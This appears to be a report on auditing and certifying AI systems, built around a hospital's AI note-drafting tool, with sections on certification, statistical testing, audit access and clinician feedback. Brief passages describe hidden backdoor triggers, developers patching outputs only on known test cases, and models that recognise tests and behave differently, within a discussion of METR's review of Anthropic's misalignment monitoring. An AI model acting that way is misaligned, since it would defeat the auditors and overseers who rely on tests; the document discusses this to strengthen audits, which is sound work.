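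### Self-regulation without auditors

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is an example of a process standard that companies adopted without outside checks. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created it in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster and a long fall in public confidence. Members had to follow more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no emission levels, and companies chose their own targets. They assessed their own progress each year and sent the results to the association, signed by the chief executive. The association had never expelled a member for falling short.

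King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the programme against public emissions data from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity. For each line of business and year, they estimated how much a facility of a given size would emit, then measured how far each facility was above or below that estimate. This let them compare large and small plants, although some differences between plants remained.

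Dirtier firms were more likely to join. So were larger firms, better-known firms and those that concentrated on chemicals, all of which had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. After joining, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. This effect was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they cautioned against claiming that the programme did harm, but they were more confident that it had not helped members improve faster. In several estimates from a later plant-level analysis, members' plants raised the toxicity-weighted intensity of their air pollution by 7–9% relative to other plants, while the average plant was cutting it by about 6% a year.

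King and Lenox also considered that members might have looked dirtier at the start only because they reported their emissions more carefully than other firms. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members were falling behind an improving industry.

Like ISO/IEC 42001, Responsible Care requires activities and leaves the organisation to set its own targets for results. But Responsible Care did not require outside verification at the time, whereas a certifier can refuse, suspend or withdraw an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. King and Lenox's study therefore doesn't show that AI certification will fail. They suggested that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", and King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that more successful programmes often use third parties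 to check compliance. Certifiers are outsiders, but their clients pay them, and how well informed they are depends on what they get to see.

### Better firms, or firms that improved?

Certified companies may outperform others because certification improved them, or because companies that were already better were more likely to seek it. Researchers call the second explanation selection. Levine and Toffel removed part of its effect by matching similar companies, and Potoski and Prakash did so by controlling for past performance. Neither method fully removes differences that the data don't record, such as a new chief executive who cares about quality and decides to pursue a certificate.

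A hospital that only wants to pick a good supplier doesn't need to know whether audits make suppliers more careful or careful suppliers are just more likely to get certified. Suppose half of all notes suppliers are careful, and 60% of careful suppliers get certified compared with 30% of careless ones. A certified supplier then has a 67% chance of being careful, even if the audit changed nothing. But if careless suppliers are more eager to get certified because they have more need to reassure buyers, and the two percentages are reversed, the chance falls to 33%. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, attracted careless firms in this way. No data show which pattern holds for ISO/IEC 42001.

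The distinction matters more to a government or large hospital group considering making the certificate compulsory. Once every supplier must have one, it no longer helps buyers tell careful suppliers from the rest, except by excluding those that fail the audit. The requirement would then have to justify its cost mainly by improving suppliers, and there is no evidence on whether it does this for AI.

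The environmental results may not apply to AI either. US factories had to report their emissions to the government, so neighbours, regulators and researchers could see whether a certified plant was getting cleaner. King and Lenox noted that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. No public register records the allergies that the notes tool omits. If ISO 14001 works partly because outsiders can compare a plant's commitments with its emissions, ISO/IEC 42001 could work less well until somebody measures and publishes AI systems' errors.

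### The case for certifying the process

One practical advantage of process certification, even without proof that it improves outcomes, is that it forces a company to keep records. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that a company certified for an AI agent must at least have written down that the system takes actions. After a patient has been harmed, an investigator can use the notes supplier's risk register to learn whether the supplier knew about the fault and who decided to release the tool anyway.

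Those records, and the certificate itself, can also matter in court. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard, so the certificate brings no presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats a certified management system as evidence of due care in a negligence claim. King and Lenox warned that a firm could join Responsible Care partly to have a defence ready for a future accident.

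Another benefit is that a named person becomes responsible and can stop a release. Without one, a known fault in the notes tool could go unresolved between the engineers and the sales team for months. An auditor can easily find the name in a document. It is harder to establish whether the person uses the power, and Boiral's cases are a reason not to take an organisation chart at face value.

Certification can also encourage a company to use AI. Fushida, who heads technology governance at NTT DATA, describes AI governance as a "driver" for the company's AI use rather than a brake. This may well be true of a company that had held back because nobody knew who could approve a new system, but it is one certified company's account of its own decision.

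Certifiers argue that the certificate helps buyers compare suppliers. BSI (2025), for example, says ISO/IEC 42006 lets customers distinguish credible AI governance from "unchecked claims". This is a fair reason to prefer an accredited certificate to a supplier's own assurance. The argument is weaker for choosing between two certified suppliers, since their scopes, controls and objectives may differ.

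BSI supports its argument with a survey of 8,911 working professionals in eight countries, in which 63% of senior leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation validated them. This shows demand for outside checks, but an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor doesn't validate tools. Some of those leaders might trust a certified supplier's product because they wrongly believe someone has validated it.

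Record-keeping and assigned responsibility are the best supported of these benefits, because certification requires both and an auditor can check for them. Certification also gives some limited help in comparing suppliers. Some results from ISO 14001 indirectly support the claim that certification makes products safer, but others contradict it, and no evidence from AI supports it yet.

### What a hospital may infer

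If the certificate's scope names the notes tool and the certifier is accredited, a hospital can reasonably infer that the supplier has identified risks, made people responsible for them and shown the certifier some evidence that it follows its procedures. The hospital could then skip part of a long supplier questionnaire. It cannot reasonably infer from the certificate that the tool's drafts are accurate, that they are equally accurate for all patients, or that the tool is lawful to use.

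| What the supplier shows | What the hospital may infer | What it still needs to ask |
|---|---|---|
| A certificate whose scope names the notes tool | Auditors examined how the supplier manages the tool | How often do drafts omit or invent something important? |
| A certificate for the supplier's internal use of AI | The supplier has some experience of governing AI | Who, if anyone, has examined the product? |
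| A certificate held by the company behind the language model | That company manages the services in its scope | What did the notes supplier test after building on the model? |
| A surveillance audit with no findings | Auditors found no failures in what they sampled | Which versions has the supplier released since? |
| No certificate | Very little, as few organisations have one | Can the supplier produce the same records anyway? |

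A small supplier may lack a certificate because it can't afford the audit or spent the money on testing. Even if it shows the hospital a sound independent comparison of drafts with recordings, the hospital should ask who will repeat the comparison when the model changes. A management system is meant to settle questions like this.

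## How can an outside auditor test the AI system itself?

To measure how often the notes tool makes mistakes, an auditor has to run it on consultations and compare its drafts with what the doctor and patient said. Most of the choices that determine whether the result is meaningful come before testing starts.

### Fixing the claim and drawing the cases

The auditor first writes down the tool's intended use and a claim specific enough for a test to disprove. The claim might be that "in general-practice consultations in English between one doctor and one adult patient, version 4.2 makes a serious error in fewer than 1% of drafts." Testing that claim would give little evidence about how the tool performs in a children's ward.

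Suppliers may never have made a claim this definite. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify, and worries that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". Cotra is writing about the risk that humanity loses control of AI, which nobody has settled how to measure. The notes tool is easier to test, because a reviewer can usually tell whether an allergy is in the note. If the supplier has made no definite claim, the auditor can draft one and ask the supplier to agree to it before testing.

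Before seeing the drafts, the auditor also needs to define which errors count as serious, such as an omitted allergy, a wrong drug or dose, or a record of an examination that never took place. Otherwise, the supplier can argue that any error found was minor.

An auditor should choose a measure that fits the whole system. Counting wrongly transcribed words is easy, but it gives a missing "um" the same weight as a missing "not", and it misses any errors the language model makes when it turns the transcript into a note. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, criticise a study of melanoma software for claiming to audit AI systems while measuring only how well the models classified images.

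To estimate an error rate, the auditor needs a random sample of the hospital's real consultations, including those where the doctor threw the draft away. A sample of signed notes would leave out some of the worst drafts. The supplier should not choose the cases or see them in advance.

Random samples often miss rare dangers, so the auditor can also stage difficult consultations. An actor might mention a penicillin allergy while the doctor is talking, or state one dose and then correct it. The audit report should present these results separately, because a 10% failure rate on cases designed to be hard doesn't predict the rate in an ordinary clinic.

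### Deciding what the note should contain

To test an AI tool that drafts doctors' notes, the auditor checks each draft against a reference answer. The doctor's signed note is a poor reference, even though it already exists, because the doctor wrote it by editing the draft. If the tool left out an allergy and the doctor didn't notice, both documents omit it and the auditor records no error.

It is safer to have two clinicians listen to each recording without seeing the draft and list what a safe note must contain. A third can settle their disagreements. Some questions will stay open, such as where the pain is when a patient says "it hurts here" and points. The auditor should count these cases separately instead of guessing.

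The auditor should also report how often the two clinicians disagreed. If they disagree on one draft in ten about whether an error is serious, the audit cannot reliably distinguish a tool with a 1% error rate from one with a 2% rate.

A language model can grade thousands of drafts cheaply, but it may miss the same errors as the model that wrote them. Clinicians therefore need to check a random sample of its grades, including those for drafts it passed.

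### How many cases are enough

A tester who finds no omitted allergy in 500 consultations can conclude with 95% confidence only that the omission rate is below about 0.6%. The same calculation works for any kind of error. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent drafts contain no serious error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 300 error-free drafts, the upper limit is therefore about 1%.

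An auditor who finds no serious errors in 300 randomly chosen drafts can report with 95% confidence that the serious error rate is at most 1%. At a hospital where the system drafts 2,000 notes a week, a 1% rate would still mean 20 serious errors a week.

One serious error in the sample raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 drafts. The auditor would need about 475 drafts with only one serious error to get back to 1%. An auditor who keeps adding drafts until the figure looks good will pass too many bad tools, so the auditor has to set the sample size and pass mark in the plan before testing starts.

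A test that allows no errors can also fail good products. A tool with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would still have a 78% chance of failing the 300-draft test. Its supplier could reasonably ask for a larger test that allows a few errors.

Checking error rates in subgroups requires a much larger sample. Suppose 5% of consultations involve an interpreter. A random sample of 300 would include about 15 of them, and if the auditor found no serious errors in those 15 drafts, the upper bound on the serious error rate would still be about 18%. To get 300 interpreter consultations, the auditor would need to sample about 6,000 consultations. If two clinicians each spent 15 minutes on every case, that would take 3,000 hours.

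When the booking system records who needs an interpreter, the auditor can draw 300 cases from that group, which takes 150 hours. This method rarely works for accents or speech impairments, because a hospital may have no record of them.

The more groups an auditor compares, the more likely it is that at least one will look worse by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, that likelihood is 64%. The auditor should list the groups beforehand and use fresh cases to retest any that stand out.

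The 3/*n* rule assumes the drafts are independent. If all 300 came from ten doctors, and most errors depended on how each doctor spoke or placed the microphone, the sample would provide much weaker evidence than 300 independent cases. The rule also assumes the clinicians catch every serious error. If they catch only 80%, the upper bound rises from 1% to 1.25%.

### Testing again after an update

The result applies only to the version and set-up that the auditor tested. After an update, the auditor can run the old and new versions on the same recordings and ask clinicians to review the drafts that differ. This usually takes fewer cases than testing each version on a separate sample, because neither version gets easier consultations. Some of the recordings should be new each time, in case the supplier has tuned the tool to the old ones.

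Running the same 50 recordings every week would take little effort and could reveal an unannounced change in a rented language model, though 50 is too few to measure a low error rate.

The language model behind a tool can also become unavailable. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial start-up, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted service for more than 60 accounts. An auditor could switch off the notes tool's connection to its language model and check whether the doctor gets a clear warning or an incomplete note.

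### What each level of access reveals

How much an auditor can test depends on access. A certifier working under ISO/IEC 42006 may proceed without code or raw data if it judges the remaining evidence adequate, but testing the system itself requires at least being able to run it.

| Access | What the auditor can find out about the notes tool | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How often drafts are wrong on the auditor's own recordings | Performance with real patients, and the cause of an error |
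| Logs and data | Errors in real use, unannounced version changes, and whether test cases were in the training data | Errors that left no trace in the logs |
| Model internals | Unusual inputs that make the model fail, and some of the reasons | Faults in the hospital's templates or record system |
| Staff and documents | Faults that the supplier knew about, and who decided to release the tool anyway | Faults that nobody noticed |

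Logs are often the most useful addition for a tool like this. When a draft contains the wrong drug, the speech recogniser may have misheard the name or the language model may have changed it. An auditor can't tell which from the draft alone, but usually can from the stored transcript.

The supplier may be unable to give an auditor access to the model's internals. If it rents the language model, only the model's developer can grant that access, and a small supplier has little power to make the developer do so.

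### Is it enough to query the system?

As of January 2024, publicly known outside audits of the leading AI models had mostly consisted of sending queries and reading the answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this was too little. Companies had reasons to prefer query-only audits. In 2021, while lobbying the EU on the draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example.

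Casper and colleagues call access "black-box" when auditors can only query the system and see its outputs. With "white-box" access, auditors can also examine the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), observe its internal activity and train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as training data, code, documentation and internal test results. It complements white-box access because an auditor who has all the weights may still not know what data the model was trained on.

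Their case against relying on queries rests on several limits:

- Nobody can try every input, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss a backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour.
- The auditor cannot test components separately. A filter might be hiding a model's bad outputs, and the auditor would see only what got through.
- A developer that knows the test can correct the outputs on the test cases and leave the underlying fault in place.
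- A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its internal reasoning remains biased.

White-box access lets the auditor calculate which small changes to an input would make the model more likely to fail, instead of guessing. Further training can also reveal harmful abilities that ordinary queries do not.

Giving auditors access to a model's weights could leak the developer's most valuable asset. As a compromise, Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors analyze the model through a controlled interface that prevents them from copying its weights. They say this permits every white-box technique they list except copying. They also suggest secure rooms and legal safeguards like those auditors in other industries already use.

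*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access is the minimum for an informative audit. Queries give concrete evidence about the specific system being audited, work regardless of the model's internal design, and carry less risk than deeper access. AI systems also suit this method because an auditor can query them repeatedly. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs more than queries.

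These positions are compatible, and which matters more depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that serious errors occur in fewer than 1% of drafts, running the tool on a good random sample of recordings gives the most direct evidence, and access to the model's weights would add little. Queries give much weaker support to a claim that a model will never do something rare and catastrophic, especially if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

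### What the public version left out

In the same report, Anthropic judged that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, read the company's internal version, so it could compare the public evidence with the private evidence.

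Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the public version, however carefully, could have been too confident in the monitoring.

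Jurkovic and colleagues also disclosed terms that affect how much readers can rely on their review. They describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report, so they checked Anthropic's account of its systems and not the systems themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions during the company's review.

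METR has since gained more access. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team, and that it would not be able to veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. The October and November reviews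 cover different risks, so comparing them cannot show how much the extra access changed METR's conclusions.

A hospital reading an audit of the notes tool should look for the same disclosures. A clean report is much less reassuring if the supplier chose which error logs to hand over or could delete findings before publication.

### Auditing without an invitation

If an auditor tests a system without the supplier's consent, the supplier can't choose the cases, prepare for the test or veto the report. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ guessed gender from photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians. Among the three systems, the highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

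When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), all three companies from the first audit had released versions that made fewer errors on darker-skinned women. Amazon's software, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women. The difference suggests that publicity helped, though three companies are a small sample and may have been planning improvements anyway.

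Contracts are a common obstacle to outside audits. A supplier's terms may ban fake accounts, automated queries or attempts to work out how the product functions. Some business software licences also forbid customers to publish performance tests without permission. Researchers who ignore these terms risk being sued or losing their accounts. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data volunteers collected through a browser extension.

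Researchers in the United States have also worried about prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers. *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) concerned researchers who wanted to create fake profiles to look for discrimination on job sites. A federal court ruled that merely breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under that law. A year later, in *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court read the law narrowly but left open whether limits in a contract can make access unauthorised. Neither ruling stops a supplier from suing for breach of contract.

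Patient confidentiality keeps an uninvited researcher from testing the notes tool on real consultations, so the researcher has to stage them with actors. These tests can prove that a fault exists, for example if the tool omits the same allergy from its notes each time the actors repeat a scene. The supplier should then explain the fault. But the researcher may be testing different settings from the ones a hospital uses.

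### How far the methods have got

Published work on auditing whole AI systems is still mostly at the design stage. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 on audits that look beyond the model to how the parts of a system work together and fit their surroundings. They compare AI auditing with aviation, where safety rules require such audits. They attribute the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, partly to a control software update that went into service without adequate review and to pilots' lack of training in countering its errors.

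The notes tool could fail in a similar way. The language model might write a correct draft that the hospital's software then files under the wrong patient, or a template might cut off the line that lists an allergy. An auditor who tests only the model would find neither fault.

Of the 58 documents, 65.5% propose or conceptualise an audit approach rather than applying an existing one. Over half specify no auditor role, and nearly three-quarters use an internal approach. Fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. Health care is the most common application, at 34.5%.

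The documents also differ widely in what they assess. Davis and colleagues counted 33 qualities, with technical performance the most common. Compatibility between components, which would cover the link between the notes tool and the patient record, appears in only 10.3% of the documents. Many of the designs were shaped by who had access to the data and the model, which is often why developers took part. Only about a quarter of the documents discuss the involvement of outside vendors.

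Davis and colleagues conclude that most of these audits look more like evaluations than formal audits. Their searches ended in November 2024 and relied mainly on academic databases, so they probably missed some commercial audits and everything more recent. The review is better evidence about the research literature than about what auditors now do for clients.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a more complete procedure and reports some early tests of it. The assessor first identifies who fills each role, from the organisation's leaders and developers to end-users and the people the system affects. A chart of responsibilities and a set of interview questions help the assessor decide what to ask each person. The assessor also collects data, code, models and documents.

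The assessor then uses a scoring grid to rate each stage of the system's life, from the original reason for building it to monitoring after launch. Process and outcome get separate ratings, on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The final report gives the whole system one of four grades, the lowest of which is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". A supplier of the notes tool that withheld all its recordings could receive that grade instead of a favourable report with a caveat that readers might miss.

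Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on a private firm's tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already shut down, and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed four people about the tagging tool and seven about the housing tool. The interviews uncovered problems that test queries would have missed. One employee said the tagging team had ended up "building something that no one was asking for". A user of the housing tool wanted to know how it affected the people it was meant to help but had no way to find out.

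Six experts in assurance, auditing or governance also assessed the procedure after a ten-minute presentation. Most found it sound and expected it to be usable, but one thought it too general and another could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. The researchers recruited the experts through their own networks and snowball sampling. Part of the funding came from a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that would stand to gain from a market for third-party assurance.

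The two pilots showed that the interviews can reveal organisational problems. But Kim and colleagues did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so the pilots barely tested the half of the grid that rates outcomes, where an auditor would record how many of the notes tool's drafts were wrong.

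## What can clinicians' feedback tell an auditor?

Doctors who use the notes tool read far more drafts than an auditor could test, about 100,000 a year at a hospital that produces 2,000 notes a week. They were also in the room when the patient spoke. Their ratings, corrections and complaints can alert an auditor to faults that a test of 300 drafts would miss. But this feedback is a poor guide to how often the tool makes mistakes, because doctors don't notice every error and report only some of those they notice.

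### Six forms of feedback

| Form | What it measures | Who usually holds it | How an outside auditor could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings inside the tool | The opinion of doctors who chose to answer | The supplier | Ask for the raw ratings and the number of drafts that nobody rated |
| Edits to drafts | How far the signed note differs from the draft | The supplier, and the hospital if it keeps the drafts | Agree access with either, with safeguards for patient data |
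| Overridden alerts | How often clinicians dismiss a warning, and sometimes why | The hospital | Ask the hospital to export its alert log |
| Incident reports | Events that somebody thought worth reporting | The hospital, and the supplier for those it hears about | Ask the hospital, which may face legal limits |
| Surveys | Users' views on workload, trust and quality | Whoever ran the survey | Ask for the questions and the response rate, or run a new survey |
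| Structured case review | Errors that reviewers find by comparing notes with recordings | Whoever commissioned it | Commission one with the hospital's help |

An auditor hired by the supplier can usually get the supplier's data, but needs the hospitals' agreement for the rest. Incident reports are the hardest to get. Under a 2005 US federal law, many of the reports that hospitals send to patient safety organisations are confidential, so a hospital may refuse to share them.

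The hospital may also depend on the supplier for data about its own doctors. When the University of California, Davis, tested a note-drafting tool, the supplier could provide edit data for only 960 of 7,545 notes because of technical problems. The University of California, Irvine, had both the drafts and the signed versions, so its researchers could compare them without relying on a supplier's summary. A hospital that wants an outside audit later should therefore keep the drafts.

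### What doctors report about drafted notes

The Davis trial is a good example of clinician ratings because the doctors had to say what was wrong and how much it mattered. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31 physicians volunteered to use the tool for two months in 2024. The researchers asked each physician to assess 20 drafts. Most assessed fewer, even though the form took a median of only 38 seconds to fill in. In total, the physicians returned 356 assessments, 57% of the number requested and 4.7% of all the notes.

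The physicians reported omissions in 18% of these drafts, invented content in 11.5%, and, in 9.3%, real information that the tool had wrongly included or misattributed. They graded each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if left uncorrected. Nineteen drafts, or 5.3%, contained an error graded 4 or 5. One draft told the patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, though the doctor had not proposed it. Another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes.

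Taylor and colleagues describe the notes as generally of high quality, since 94.7% had no error in the two most serious grades. At a hospital with 2,000 notes a week, the remaining 5.3% would be over 100 drafts with a potentially serious error for a doctor to catch. But the sample behind these percentages wasn't random, because the physicians were early adopters who assessed drafts from their own clinics on two days, and some assessed many more than others.

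*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Hawaii Pacific Health in which 79 clinicians produced more than 25,600 notes with another tool. The researchers analysed ratings of 494 notes, about 2% of the total. Clinicians gave 86.6% of these notes one of the top two grades for accuracy and 82.5% one of the top two for thoroughness, and rated 12 "not at all" accurate. Every clinician who finished the trial also completed the surveys about workload and burnout, so a supplier could truthfully advertise a 100% survey response rate even though nobody had rated about 98% of the notes.

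In both trials, the doctors assessed drafts of their own consultations. They knew the patient and could tell when the tool had misunderstood the plan, but they had to rely on memory. At Davis, the median gap between the visit and the assessment was 3.9 hours, by which time a doctor may have seen a dozen other patients. Omissions are particularly easy to miss because nothing in the note shows that something was left out, as Sorin and Klang (2026) point out in *AI Scribe Safety*.

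### Why an edit may not be an error

Edits have one big advantage over ratings because doctors produce them without filling in a form. They also show what doctors care about. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared AI drafts with the signed versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at Irvine, who worked in 33 specialties and used tools from two suppliers. They divided the changes into 713 units and labelled what each concerned. Tests and procedures appeared in 40.0% of the units, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Changes of tone or wording were much rarer.

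Some of these edits corrected dangerous mistakes. In one, the draft gave the dose of an epilepsy drug as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed it to 500 mg. Other edits added detail that a specialist wanted, replaced a patient's phrase with a medical term, or made a diagnosis sound less certain. An auditor who counted all 713 edits as errors would overstate the tool's mistakes. Guo and colleagues also sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so their percentages describe the kinds of edits clinicians make but don't measure how many drafts need editing.

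The size of an edit is an even weaker measure. Suppliers often report the percentage of words that doctors changed. If a doctor deletes the word "no" from "no allergy to penicillin" in a 500-word note, the edit rate is 0.2%. A doctor who rewrites a correct draft in a preferred style could change 50% of the words. The Davis ear, nose and throat specialists reported no consequential errors in the 26 drafts they assessed, but they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 notes for which the supplier had data.

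Unedited drafts are also ambiguous. Doctors at Davis left 14.9% of the 960 notes unchanged, which could mean that the drafts were good or that the doctors hadn't read them properly. An auditor could look at how long each draft was open before the doctor signed it. A doctor who signed a long note after four seconds probably didn't check it.

Overridden alerts raise the same problem for decision-support software. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* uses hospital data in which clinicians saw 850,672 medication alerts in 2023 and overrode 98% of them. They can't have been wrong nearly every time, so most of the alerts were probably unnecessary. When the researchers checked 65 overridden alerts by hand, only 88% matched the patients' charts, because some alerts were missing from the charts. An auditor should do a similar check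 before relying on an alert log.

An auditor can learn more from clinicians' reasons for overriding an alert than from how often they override it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examines an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which fired 1,243 times. Clinicians overrode it 59.6% of the time, most often because they planned to repeat the measurement, which is usually sensible. Others wrote that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug or that another doctor was responsible. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against equating overrides with fatigue or unsafe care.

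A high override rate can still point the auditor to a fault in the software. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert about unverified home medication that fired when doctors opened a form before the pharmacists had finished their part, so doctors could do little except dismiss it. An auditor who asked why they kept dismissing it would have found that design fault.

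### How far reviewers agree

A structured case review avoids some of these problems because reviewers compare the note with a recording and don't know who wrote it. The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans, used this method to compare AI with people. According to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI tools and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five standardised visits. Thirty raters scored the notes blind, and the human notes scored higher in every case.

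Six raters scored each note, and the recordings included accented speech, background noise and a conversation through masks, according to NEJM Clinician. These recordings make the comparison more realistic than a test in a quiet room, but five visits are too few to estimate how often any tool makes a dangerous error in practice. The result is compatible with the favourable ratings in Hawaii, since a doctor can find a draft accurate enough and still write a better note without it.

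To measure how far reviewers agree, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which compares the agreement they observed with the agreement they would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers each flag a random 5% of notes as dangerous. They will agree on 90.5% of the notes, because both will pass most of them, but their kappa will be 0. A supplier that reports "90% agreement between reviewers" may therefore have shown very little.

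The eight coders at Irvine reached an average kappa of 0.568 when labelling edits, a level of agreement researchers generally call moderate. They had trained together and refined the labels over several rounds. Two auditors without that preparation would probably agree less often about whether a change to a dose corrected an error or just added detail.

The way a study handles disagreements also affects how good its results look. In Riyadh, pairs of reviewers listened to 55 consultations and scored the notes that a bilingual tool called Sahl AI had drafted from them. Khan, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, report an average accuracy score of 4.59 out of 5. The tool's maker is among the authors' listed affiliations. When two reviewers' scores for a note differed by two points or more, they had to look at it again and reconcile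 their scores. This is a reasonable way to catch slips, but it also removes the largest disagreements from the results. An auditor using such a study should ask for the scores from before reconciliation.

### Why doctors miss errors and don't report them

Doctors may trust the machine more than their own judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms classified correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The size of the effect may not carry over to the notes tool, both because of this design and because reading an X-ray differs from checking a note about a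 conversation one has just had. But the experiment is a good reason not to assume that senior doctors will catch every error.

Fatigue has a similar effect. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss the alerts that matter. With the notes tool, clinicians could instead develop a habit of accepting drafts. After 200 good drafts, a tired doctor may skim the next one, and the doctor's feedback will become more favourable as the checking gets worse.

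Even when doctors notice an error, they may just correct it without reporting it. Physicians in a Swiss survey preferred to tell colleagues and supervisors about problems with electronic records rather than use formal reporting channels, according to *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* identifies fear of punishment, heavy workloads and a lack of feedback as deterrents. In a study of dental students cited in *Incident and Adverse-Event Reporting in Undergraduate Dental Education*, 42.4% had witnessed a medical error but only 3.4% had reported one. Qualified doctors may behave differently, and none of these figures concern AI, but they suggest that a hospital should not assume it has few errors because it receives few reports.

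Satisfaction surveys have a different bias, because users may be grateful for saved time without knowing much about accuracy. In Hawaii, the share of clinicians who said they spent at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours fell from 31.6% to 7.6%. The record system's logs, which were analyzed only for frequent users, showed a much smaller change. Average time on notes fell by 13.6 minutes a day, while after-hours work fell by 3.6 minutes, which was not statistically significant. The survey and log figures are not directly comparable, because the survey covered all the participants. Harvey and colleagues suggest that the clinicians may have misjudged the time saved, but also that the tool may have reduced their mental effort.

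AI-drafted replies to patients' messages show a similar pattern. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that many clinicians felt less burdened, although measured time savings were inconsistent. None of these studies tested whether satisfaction depends more on time than on accuracy. An auditor can still avoid relying on satisfaction by asking about specific errors, since a doctor who loves the tool may also remember that it got three doses wrong last month.

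Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), in *AI Scribes*, argue that research has concentrated on time saved and left open whether these tools are safe. They say this is partly because many of the tools fall outside the rules for medical devices, so suppliers have had little commercial reason to publish safety data. They suggest mandatory incident reporting as one possible remedy. This would give auditors more material, but doctors would still not report omissions they hadn't noticed.

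### Thirty reports from two very different tools

An invented example shows why the number of reports is hard to interpret. Two hospitals each produce 10,000 notes with different tools. Tool A makes an error in 5% of its drafts and tool B in 1%. Doctors at both hospitals notice 60% of the errors. At the first hospital, they report only 10% of those they notice, because the form is long and nobody replies. At the second, they report 50%, because there is a button next to the draft. Each hospital therefore receives 30 reports, although tool A makes five times as many errors as tool B.

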